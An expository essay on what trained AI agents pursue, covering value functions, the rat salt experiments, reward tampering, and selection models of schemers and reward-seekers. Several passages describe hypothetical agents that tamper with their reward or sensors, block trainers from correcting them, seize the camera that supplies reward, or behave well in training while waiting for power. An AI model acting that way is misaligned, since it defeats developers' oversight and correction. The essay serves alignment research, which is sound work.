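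Byrnes considers novel plans the most troublesome case, because a planner is useful when it finds something nobody has tried. The critic has to score such a plan by its resemblance to older ones. If the plan turns out worse than expected, learning can correct the score, but this is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy the agent onto another computer.

MuZero's predictions get worse as plans become less familiar. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the video game Breakout, then compared the total reward that the learned model predicted over several steps with the true total. The error grew as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the training data, and the model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies. MuZero's search partly avoids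 this problem because it favours actions to which the policy network assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for these. The test added up predicted rewards and left out the critic, so it directly measures only the world model and the reward predictor, but the critic is also unreliable when it receives the wrong hidden state at the end of a plan.

An agent that understands how reward changes its values may also interfere with that process. People who leave their phones across the room to avoid checking Facebook are cutting off a reward to protect a goal they already have. Byrnes expects capable AI systems to protect their current values in similar ways, unless their designers can make them accept correction.

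### What it means for a value function to be correct

Byrnes originally wrote that the value function is bound to differ from the reward function because the two take different inputs. A reward function can take anything its programmer chooses, such as whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function takes concepts in the agent's world model. Someone who has never conceived of football can't like it or plan to watch it, even if they would find it rewarding. People can also like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no ordinary reward function could evaluate.

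In the discussion below *My AGI Threat Model*, a commenter replied that nobody wants the value function and the reward function to be equal. If an agent receives reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A value function is aligned with a reward function when it solves the Bellman equation for that reward function and a given world model. Byrnes accepted the correction and now compares the value function with the sum of rewards.

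The correction weakens the example of the addictive drug. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 10 now and addiction then gives a reward of −2 at every later step. With a discount of 0.9, the return is 10 − 18 = −8, so an agent with a perfectly accurate value function would also refuse the drug. The refusal shows that people act on something other than immediate reward, as any agent with a critic should. It would show that their values depart from the return only if taking the drug had the higher return and they still refused.

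The commenter's definition also depends on which world model is meant. After the coffee moved, the robot's critic was still correct for its outdated model of the room, but not for the actual room. A planner can also do badly with a critic that is accurate on average. If the critic scores 999 plans correctly, none of them above 0.9, and gives a worthless plan a score of 5, its average error is only 0.005, but the planner will choose the worthless plan. The commenter therefore suggested that an aligned value function must also avoid catastrophic mistakes, or make them only with very low probability.

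### Ends and means

In the original three-cell example, cell A got a value of 0.9 only because it was on the way to the coffee. A critic gives ends and means the same kind of score, because the score doesn't show whether the reward comes now or later. Byrnes thinks the brain's value function has no built-in distinction between ends and means either.

Valuing the means to a goal is often useful. An AI that wants to invent a better microscope and realizes it first needs a smaller laser must come to value the laser. But an AI can keep valuing a means after the reason for valuing it is gone. Byrnes imagines a programmer who wants to solve climate change and wants an AI to do what he wants. The AI may come to value solving climate change for its own sake, and could then resist if the programmer changed his mind.

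Even a robot that keeps learning needs time to devalue a means. Suppose someone removes the coffee for good and the step size is 0.5. On the next trip, V(B) falls from 1 to 0.5, but V(A) stays at 0.9 because the robot leaves A before it discovers that the coffee is gone. V(A) doesn't fall until the second trip, when it drops to 0.675.

Rats can show a more persistent version of this. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), another essay by Byrnes, cites a 1982 finding that rats that have pressed a lever for food often enough keep pressing it after the food has lost its appeal. He compares them to someone who has walked to the shelf for candy so often that they find themselves walking there without thinking of candy.

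Planning agents differ in how much they confuse ends with means. When MuZero plays video games, it predicts the reward for each step separately from the value of the next state, so the search includes information about which steps should bring reward. Beyond the last step of the search, MuZero has only the critic's estimate of total future reward, which doesn't separate the reward by step.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

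Byrnes's confidence in this architecture comes partly from neuroscience. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal a temporal-difference error. In recordings from monkeys, these neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead. If the juice then did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time the juice was due.

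The error formula gives this pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and the discount is 0.9, the juice produces an error of 1 before learning. After learning, the state that follows the cue has a value of 1, so the unexpected cue produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The juice now produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and its absence produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1.

In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward function is a set of innate circuits that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and the critic is in a region called the striatum. The dopamine recordings are good evidence that brains learn something like a critic, but much weaker evidence about goals, because an agent that planned explicitly for future reward could learn from the same errors.

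### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A rat experiment tests more directly whether learned values determine what an animal wants. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats that when a metal lever appeared with a sound, a tube would squirt salt water into their mouths. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever.

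The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance and sniffed and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not rise. When their sodium levels returned to normal, they lost much of their interest in the salt lever.

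This could not have happened if the rats had stored only one number for each lever. The number for the salt lever was negative after training, and nothing had happened since to change it. Temporal-difference learning would have made the lever attractive only gradually, after the rats had tasted salt and liked it. The rats must have stored something more specific, such as the link between the lever and a salty taste, and re-evaluated it according to what their bodies needed.

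Robinson and Berridge describe this with a formula in which the body's state adjusts the learned value:

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next state)

In the state the rats trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and adds nothing to wanting. Suppose r is −1 and nothing of value follows. If salt appetite raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3 and wanting rises from −1 to about 2. The sugar lever did not become more attractive, so a general rise in motivation would not explain the result, and κ has to depend on what each cue predicts.

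Another study with salt supports the same conclusion. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When later tested with no liquid present, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the researchers switched which group was sodium-deprived, the groups' preferences also switched.

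But a similar experiment with thirst had the opposite result. Byrnes describes how Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever, so these rats did have to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

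Timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, while the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related study, rats trained while hungry kept pressing a food lever when full but seldom opened the flap to get the food. It seems that stored values controlled the early step of pressing the lever, and the rats' current state controlled the last step of opening the flap.

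Byrnes proposes that the brain has many small predictors alongside its critic, each for a particular bodily reaction such as salivation. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem score these predictions according to the body's needs. The critic's predictions extend far into the future, while most of the others extend only seconds ahead. He also allows for a simpler explanation, that the rats had sometimes been slightly short of salt before the experiment and their critic generalized from that.

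If his main explanation is right, part of the evaluation happens outside the learned value function, in the innate system that also supplies reward. The claim that an agent consults its value function and not its reward function would then be too simple even as a description of the brains that inspired it.

### Planning agents that do aim at reward

Turner's claim that reward is not the target doesn't cover agents that plan with an explicit model, and some of these do aim at reward. In the coffee world, the faulty wall gives a reward of 10 for each push. Suppose a robot in A uses MuZero's formula with a two-step search and has never touched the wall. Its reward predictor gives pushing a reward of 0 and its critic values A at 0.9, so two pushes score 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Fetching the coffee scores 0.9, so the robot does that. If the predictor has somehow learned about the fault, perhaps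 from a description, two pushes score 10 + 9 + 0.73 = 19.73, and the robot pushes the wall although its critic hasn't changed.

Byrnes describes a planner with no separate term for predicted reward. Its world model could contain the fact that pushing the wall gives a reward of 10, but the robot would push only if its value function scored that plan highly. When discussing his threat model, he compares the value function to a messy utility function, and reward to an outsider who occasionally steps in to edit it. Such an agent could come to want reward for its own sake, as some people are hedonists, but it wouldn't automatically.

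The difference shrinks as the critic gets better at predicting reward. Byrnes acknowledges that this creates a dilemma, because a critic that predicted reward perfectly would give tampering a very high score, while one that predicted it imperfectly would be misaligned by his own definition. He concludes that some updates are bad even though they make the critic more accurate. *Reward Function Design* describes the choice as one between over-sculpting and under-sculpting an agent's desires. With too much training, the desires fit the errors in the reward function. If training stops early, the desires depend on the path training happened to take.

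The human case seems to support Byrnes's side, since people plan and yet many say they would refuse a machine that simulated a life of perfect experiences. Defenders of the reward view can answer that people do aim at reward but forecast it badly, because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs years of simulated pleasure. This answer is hard to test, because almost any refusal of reward could count as a bad forecast unless someone can measure the forecast separately from the choice.

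Whether an artificial agent's goals lie in its learned value function depends largely on its algorithm. The agent aims more directly at reward when more of a plan's score comes from accurate reward predictions and less comes from the critic.

Language models fit neither description neatly. Byrnes treats them as a different class of algorithm because he thinks most of their abilities come from imitating text, though he wrote in 2025 that a growing share came from reinforcement learning. Even without a separate critic, the network may contain a forecast of how well its answer is going. To locate a goal there, researchers would have to find the forecast and also show that altering it changes what the model chooses to do.

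## The view that trained agents will pursue reward or their own selection

If the coffee robot plans with an accurate reward predictor, it gives up on coffee as soon as it learns that each push on the faulty wall gives a reward of 10. Some researchers expect capable trained agents to end up like this robot, and they have two separate arguments. The first is about what ideal agents, which maximize future reward by definition, would do if they could interfere with that reward. The second is about why training would produce such agents.

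### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, published in 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents modelled on AIXI, the idealized reward maximizer. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace its observations, including its reward, with anything it likes. They compared four agents:

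- The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, so it sets the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to meet some condition, such as showing a cup of coffee, so it sets the box to show one.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation, so it sets the box to show a sequence it already knows.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to learn which theories of the world are true. The box can only show it what it has programmed, which teaches it nothing, so it has no use for the box.

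The first three agents all measure success by their inputs, so the problem isn't limited to reward. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can overwrite the agent's program. Under reasonable conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box keeps giving it the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, also from 2011, contrasts maximizing reward with maximizing a utility function over outcomes. Suppose the coffee robot is in B and can tape a photograph of coffee over its sensor, which would report a reward of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the photograph is worth 10 in reward and the real coffee 1, so a reward maximizer tapes the photograph over its sensor. A robot that maximizes the number of real cups fetched predicts that the photograph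 will bring none, so it moves right to fetch the real coffee.

Dewey argued that designers can't solve this by tying the reward more tightly to their goal, because the agent still gains whenever it can get the reward without achieving the goal. Nobody knows how to write down a utility function for everything people care about, so he proposed an agent that considers many candidate utility functions, updates their probabilities as evidence comes in, and maximizes their probability-weighted average. This is close to the view that reward is evidence of what people want. However, an agent that learns its goal from what people tell it may gain by getting them to ask for something easy.

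### Which designs have a motive to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues sorted agent designs by their motives. They drew a diagram for each design, with arrows showing what affects what. An agent can have a motive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the quantity it maximizes. Designers can therefore remove the motive by breaking that path.

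Suppose the robot is in A, the coffee is in C, and the trainer is about to replace the coffee rule with one that gives a reward of 10 for every push against the wall. The robot can block the trainer, but doing so takes one step. What the robot does depends on which reward function it uses to score its plans.

| How the robot scores a plan | Value of letting the trainer proceed | Value of blocking, then fetching coffee | What it does |
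|---|---|---|---|
| By whichever rule is in force at each step | 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100 | 0.81 | Welcomes the change |
| By today's rule, knowing that its later self will follow the new one | 0 | 0.81 | Blocks the trainer |
| By today's rule, assuming that its later self will still follow it | 0.9 | 0.81 | Ignores the trainer and sets off for the coffee |

The first robot would also change the rule if it could. The other two have no such motive, because pushing the wall is worth nothing under the current rule. The second robot's fault is that it resists correction. The third accepts correction only because it falsely assumes, when planning, that it will still want coffee after the change.

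These designs protect the reward function but not its inputs, and the robot with the photograph tampers only with the inputs. Everitt and colleagues propose computing reward from the agent's best estimate of the actual state of the world. A robot that has just taped up a photograph knows it isn't looking at coffee. This works only if the agent's beliefs are good and the designers can express their goal in terms of those beliefs.

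### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a magic box that displays how well the world is going as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward is the number on the box, and that reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

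Suppose the box shows 0.5, the discount is 0.99, and running the experiment reduces reward by 0.1. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent then gains 0.5 per step from then on, a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The agent should therefore run the experiment if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of more than 0.1/50, or 0.2%. The paper works when the agent tries it, because the reward does come through the camera. The agent then has a reason to acquire whatever resources will keep anyone from removing the paper.

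Cohen and colleagues list six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. The experiment is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
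6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent tests the camera and then prefers the paper. The fifth implies that some course of action would secure the camera permanently, and the sixth that people would fail to prevent it. Someone who rejects only the last two should still expect tampering, but on a scale that people can stop. Someone who rejects the third can hold that the agent never takes the camera hypothesis seriously, though in this example the agent would have to give that hypothesis a probability below one in 500.

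The setting also assumes that the agent plans for long-run reward, and Ring and Orseau's result needs this assumption too. An agent that cared only about the next step would gain 0.5 from the paper and nothing from guarding it. Turner can accept all these results, since he denies only that ordinary training produces the kind of agent they assume.

### Selection for whatever gets selected

The second argument, developed most fully in Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), is meant to supply that missing step. In their model, a "cognitive pattern" is any computation inside an AI that affects its actions, such as a habit of grabbing trash when trash is in view. Its influence is how much the AI's behaviour would change without it. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers a pattern's influence according to the results of the behaviour it produces,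 so the most influential patterns after training should be those whose behaviour led to their own reinforcement.

Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to lead to some result X. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term only to predict behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything like a motive. X can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one.

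Their main tool is a causal graph. For a model that learns to write code, it runs roughly like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run results

"Deployment" is the period after training when the AI does useful work. To predict whether training favours a motivation, you find its target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target would also increase the motivation's influence in deployment.

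Targets to the left of influence, such as reward, pass this test because they cause influence. Some targets to the right also pass. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run can make more of them if it has influence in deployment, so it tries to score well during training.

Other targets share a cause with selection but do not themselves cause it. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its reward. If it can get one only by passing the tests, training reinforces this motivation. If it can edit the log directly, it can raise the number without raising the reward used in training, so training does not reinforce the motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris summarize the rule as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", provided the target remains correlated with selection when the AI tries to raise it.

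The motivation developers intended is usually at a disadvantage. Suppose a task has ten tests worth one point each, one of them mistaken, and a reward model adds up to 5 points for code that looks good. A model that writes correct code might pass nine tests and get 3 points for looks, a total of 12. A model that also satisfies the mistaken test and polishes its code for the reward model gets 15. Developers can reduce the gap by repairing the tests. They can also use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training to ask for whatever earns reward, here passing every test and polishing the code for the reward model, so that a model that follows instructions also scores 15.

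### Three ways to get the highest score

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motivation that would do as well as possible in training on this graph.

Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that closely causes it. A reward-seeker is the best-known example.

Schemers want something, such as paperclips, that influence in deployment would help them get. They behave well in training to get it, so they might behave quite differently once they had a better way. They also have more ways to go wrong during training. For example, a schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity to seize power may act too early, and the developers will then train the motive away.

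The third family consists of mixtures of narrower motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. A kludge might combine a motive to pass tests, a motive to please a particular reward model, and a few fixed habits. Each part has to match reward only in the situations where it is active. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that was motivated to reward hack when it wrote code but behaved well in chat.

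A mixture of habits and narrow motives handles new tasks poorly. When none of a model's habits fit a task but the model can predict what would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive uses that prediction. But developers may use only a few reward functions, in which case one narrow motive for each could be enough.

Since all three families score equally well, training scores can't determine which one emerges. The outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which cover everything other than selection that makes a motivation more or less likely:

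- Simplicity favours fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal covers every situation.
- Counting favours schemers, because a great many different long-term goals would all lead to scheming.
- Speed favours mixtures, because a habit is quicker than working out what will be rewarded, and it favours fitness-seekers over schemers, who have to reason about the distant future as well.
- Disuse also counts against schemers. If scoring well is always the right move in training, the part of the network that would act differently elsewhere never gets used and may fade away.
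- Familiarity may favour the intended motivation, because the model has read descriptions of it and can imitate people who have it.

Without agreed weights for these considerations, the model doesn't yield a ranking, but it explains why early differences could matter a lot. Suppose a model uses pattern A in 30% of its attempts, B in 10% and something useless in the rest. A and B always earn 1 and the useless attempts earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4. Under the policy-gradient rule, each preference changes on average by the pattern's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average). A's preference rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The ratio of A to B grows from 3 to about 3.4, although A is no better than B. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that in a model of GRPO with an imperfect but better-than-chance grader, training converges on whichever good option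 was most probable at the start.

### Why reward-seekers are only one kind of fitness-seeker

An AI that wants reward may want any of several things that go together in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, separates three of them. A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high score for the whole attempt. A return-on-the-action seeker wants the rewards that follow its current action, because these determine how strongly training reinforces that action. A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the pattern that still controls the AI's behavior after training, whether or not this earns reward.

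Language models usually receive a single undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, so the return on every action equals that reward. The first two then behave identically, and training favours neither. They behave differently when rewards arrive during the episode and different actions have different returns.

Other details of the training algorithm favour other targets. Suppose that, because PPO limits the size of each update, a reward of 100 reinforces an action no more than a reward of 10 does. An agent that maximizes expected reward would still choose an even chance of 100 or nothing over a certain 10. An agent that sought reinforcement would choose the certain 10, which training reinforces twice as often and just as strongly. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in its group, so an answer that somehow made the others worse would have a higher advantage.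 Training could therefore favour a motive to outdo the other answers.

Developers might tell some of these motives apart with what Redwood calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the AI a very high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting, and are open that they may not deploy it if it accepts. A reward-on-the-episode seeker accepts, because nothing after the episode matters to it. An influence-seeker refuses, because accepting would end its influence, and so does a competent schemer. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and it may have good reason not to.

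Redwood thinks it is risky to focus only on reward-seekers because developers select models a second time when they test them and change the training to fix problems. A reward-seeker that reveals itself in an honest test will probably not survive this second round, but an influence-seeker might. If developers keep training until the warning signs disappear, they may get an AI that is better at hiding them. They could avoid this by keeping some tests out of training, but then they may keep finding misaligned models while their competitors move ahead.

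### A toy model of varied training

None of this establishes that a pattern as unusual as reasoning about reward will spread if a model hardly ever does it to begin with. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to work out when it would. The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the AI reasons about how it will be graded. The expected reward is then:

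p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that the AI reasons about reward, s is its average score when it does (the "reward-seeking skill"), and l is its average score when it doesn't (the "local skill"). The skill gap is s − l. p, s and l all change during training, and each skill improves faster the more often the AI uses it. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so an AI can end up scoring perfectly without ever reasoning about reward.

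In a single environment, reward-seeking competes with the local skill. Reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher score and the local skill is slow to catch up. It can also win from an equal start if thinking about the grader helps the AI improve faster. But if p is tiny, the AI rarely tries reward-seeking, and the local skill usually has time to catch up.

More environments change the race if learning transfers between them. Suppose reasoning about reward in one environment makes it equally more common in all the others, while local skills don't transfer at all. Gradient ascent with N environments then gives:

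rate of change of p = N × p²(1 − p)² × (s − l)

While p is small, 1/p falls by N × (s − l) per unit of training time. If reward-seeking has an average advantage of 0.2 for 50 units of time before the local skill catches up, each environment lowers 1/p by about 0.2 × 50 = 10. If p starts at 1%, 1/p starts at 100, and it takes about ten environments to use that up.

| Number of environments | Attempts with reward-seeking after training, starting from 1% |
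|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 15 | 97% |

If p starts at 0.1% instead, 1/p starts at 1,000, and reward-seeking needs about a hundred environments to reach half of all attempts. A pattern that starts ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many environments. This example holds the advantage fixed. In the full model, the local skill also gets less practice as reward-seeking spreads, which helps reward-seeking further.

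The full model behaves similarly. *Physics of RL* defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. Plotted against the starting probability, with both on logarithmic scales, it forms nearly a straight line. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same kind of scaling. By assumption, reward-seeking in these simulations had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

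The argument depends mostly on those two assumptions. One commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward. The mathematics applies equally to arithmetic and to any other general skill that helps, such as reading instructions carefully. It supports the claim that varied training favours general patterns, but whether reasoning about the grader gives an AI an advantage depends on the actual tasks and graders. Such reasoning probably helps when a grader has predictable quirks, and may waste effort when the grader simply checks whether the answer is right.

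The same commenter wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skills, an AI might do better to keep improving those. The essay's model assumes that practicing a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the AI when it does think about reward. This assumption is unrealistic, and relaxing it would make reward-seeking win more easily, since it could then use the local skills. The essay recommends testing this account on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer.

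### Measuring the pressure on a trait

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for such measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a quantitative account of the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers verified it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and a range of models. They want to identify which pressure causes a bad trait so that developers can remove it.

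The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, offers a way to measure this kind of pressure. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts mention the grader and receive an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. The average over all attempts is 0.52. If each attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader becomes 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.52, or about 13.5%. The increase equals the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward, divided by the average reward.

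A covariance between a trait and reward doesn't show that the trait caused the reward. The model may mention the grader mostly on easy problems, or mostly when it is also checking its work. Training then makes the mentions more common even though they don't contribute to the reward, and a developer who penalized them would not be addressing its cause. Finding the cause requires separating the trait's own effect on reward from the effects of whatever accompanies it.

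Such measurements could also help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A fair test would keep the total amount of training fixed, because each added environment in the table above also added training. Suppose the total is 750 units. In a single environment, the local skill catches up after 50 units, and the other 700 do not increase reward-seeking, which ends at 1.1%. With 15 environments, each local skill gets only 50 units of practice, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage throughout the run and ends at 97%. Developers have strong reasons to vary training anyway, since it also produces more capable models.

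### Where selection may not decide the matter

Mallen and Shlegeris accept that training stops well short of the best possible score. They think many current models finish training without some kinds of reward hacking that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried them. A model might also try a crude hack early on, get caught, and avoid even a subtle version for the rest of training. If accidents of this kind largely determine a model's final motivations, a graph of one typical episode won't predict much. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat selection as evidence about which motivations are more likely, and don't assume that the model will end up with the fittest one.

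A related objection is that pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, may largely settle the outcome of reinforcement learning in advance. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the state of the model before reinforcement learning shapes the result. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* provides some evidence from real training. It reports that the success rate of each reasoning pattern stayed fairly stable during reinforcement learning, which mainly changed how often models used each pattern.

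That finding seems to support the objection in some cases and weaken it in others. If success rates hardly change, a pattern that starts out worse than the local habits will never overtake them, but one that starts out better will keep its advantage for the whole run, which gives it time to spread even if it is rare.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* replies more directly that, under enough pressure from reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read and less accurate about what the model is doing. This would be odd if training only chose among human-like characters learned from text, so it is good evidence that strong training can take a model beyond that starting set. Strange reasoning doesn't show what the model is pursuing, however. The balance may also differ between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sided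 more with its grader after more reinforcement learning, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce this effect in the open model Olmo 3.

The selection argument also leaves out reflection, meaning what an AI concludes when it thinks about its own goals. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Redwood Research gives two reasons to think that fitness-seeking would not survive it. First, an AI that wants reward now has little reason to ensure it still wants reward later, whereas even a weak long-term goal would give it a reason to preserve that goal. Second, concepts such as "reward" and "episode" are hard to apply outside training. For example, an AI with complete control of its own reward process would have to decide what, if anything, still counted as reward.

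## The view that utility is a description from outside

On the view that utility is a description from outside, a utility function summarizes an agent's choices, and an observer should keep it only as long as it predicts what the agent does next. An observer who thought the robot wanted coffee had to find another utility function after someone moved the coffee, because the first one no longer predicted what the robot did.

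Economists often treat people the same way. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumers on what they buy, without assumptions about what goes on in their heads. Economists now call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". Suppose a customer chooses coffee over tea and tea over water. An observer can assign 2 to coffee, 1 to tea and 0 to water, and use these numbers to predict that the customer would choose coffee over water, a choice the observer hasn't seen.

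The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to beliefs and desires. His "intentional stance" predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, while the "physical stance" uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses when each works better. Someone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so the physical stance works better there. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful. The network itself doesn't search ahead when it plays, so this kind of description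 can work even for a system that does no planning.

### Every policy maximizes something

An observer who may use any utility function at all can never be wrong. Take any deterministic policy π, however odd, and let h be a complete history of observations and actions. Then define:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that always follows π is certain to get a utility of 1 in any environment, while one that departs from π even once gets 0. So π maximizes expected utility, whether it fetches coffee, spills every third cup or walks to an empty cell. If π acts partly at random, u can be 1 whenever each action is one that π might have taken. π is then optimal, but so is any other policy that mixes the same actions in different proportions.

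These functions can't be used to predict what an agent will do. Suppose an observer has watched an agent press one of two buttons ten times. The next ten presses could follow any of 1,024 sequences, and for each sequence, some function of this kind fits both the presses so far and that sequence. The observer would already need to know the agent's policy to write down the right function.

The claim that an agent maximizes utility becomes informative once the observer restricts what utility can depend on. Suppose it depends only on which drink the customer ends up with, and ties don't occur. Three drinks then allow eight patterns of pairwise choice. A utility function fits six of them, but not the two in which the choices form a circle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. With ten drinks, a utility function fits only about one pattern in ten million, so a customer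 whose choices fit one has passed a hard test. But the observer has to choose the restriction in advance. If the observer sees a circle and then lets utility also depend on the previous drink, the theory can again fit any pattern of choices.

### Whether exploitation forces agents to maximize utility

One argument seems to let us predict how advanced AI will behave without studying any particular system. An agent with circular preferences can be exploited by a money pump. Competition and training should remove such weaknesses, so advanced AI should come to maximize expected utility. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. Harris's *Summary*, a digest of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, splits the argument into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict the behaviour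 of agents that do so.

Exploitation here means a series of choices that leads to a guaranteed loss. Companies can still be exploited despite fierce competition, because their boards often decide by majority vote. Suppose one director ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, although every director is consistent. Avoiding exploitation may also be worth less than it seems. Guarding against trades that nobody will offer wastes effort, and consistent investors still lose money to people who know more about the stock market. Avoiding exploitation in general is computationally intractable.

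The second claim fails because of continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose an agent cares first about finding a cure for a disease and uses money only to break ties. It will pay $100 for a one-in-a-billion chance of the cure whenever someone offers the deal, until its money runs out. This violates continuity, so the agent doesn't maximize expected utility. But each payment buys a chance of the cure, so the agent never accepts a guaranteed loss. Bales calls such agents quasi-exploitable and sees no strong reason to expect AI to avoid being exploited this way, since paying for tiny chances may be appropriate when the stakes are very high.

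Bales argues against the third claim with a version of the construction above, a function that assigns 0 to every outcome except the one the agent expects from acting as it does. Knowledge of how developers trained a system could narrow down its utility function, but any predictions may then come entirely from the assumptions about training.

The triviality problem also affects the exploitation argument. Someone who pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange, then $1 to swap back, is worse off only if they care about fruit and money and not about swapping. People happily pay for fairground rides that end where they began. The argument therefore shows a loss only if it restricts what utility can depend on.

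Harris allows a more modest claim, that AI systems may approximately avoid exploitation in particular contexts, such as those where someone is likely to exploit them. A trading program, for example, will probably make consistent choices about money, because its competitors profit from any inconsistency. This is a useful prediction about trading programs, but it gives little reason to expect one utility function to cover everything a system does.

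### Agent or device

If any behaviour can count as goal-directed, an observer needs a way to decide when a goal is the better explanation. Orseau and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" explanation names a goal and predicts actions that serve it. If both start out equally likely, the probability that a system is an agent is:

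P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. M_device is the same for devices.

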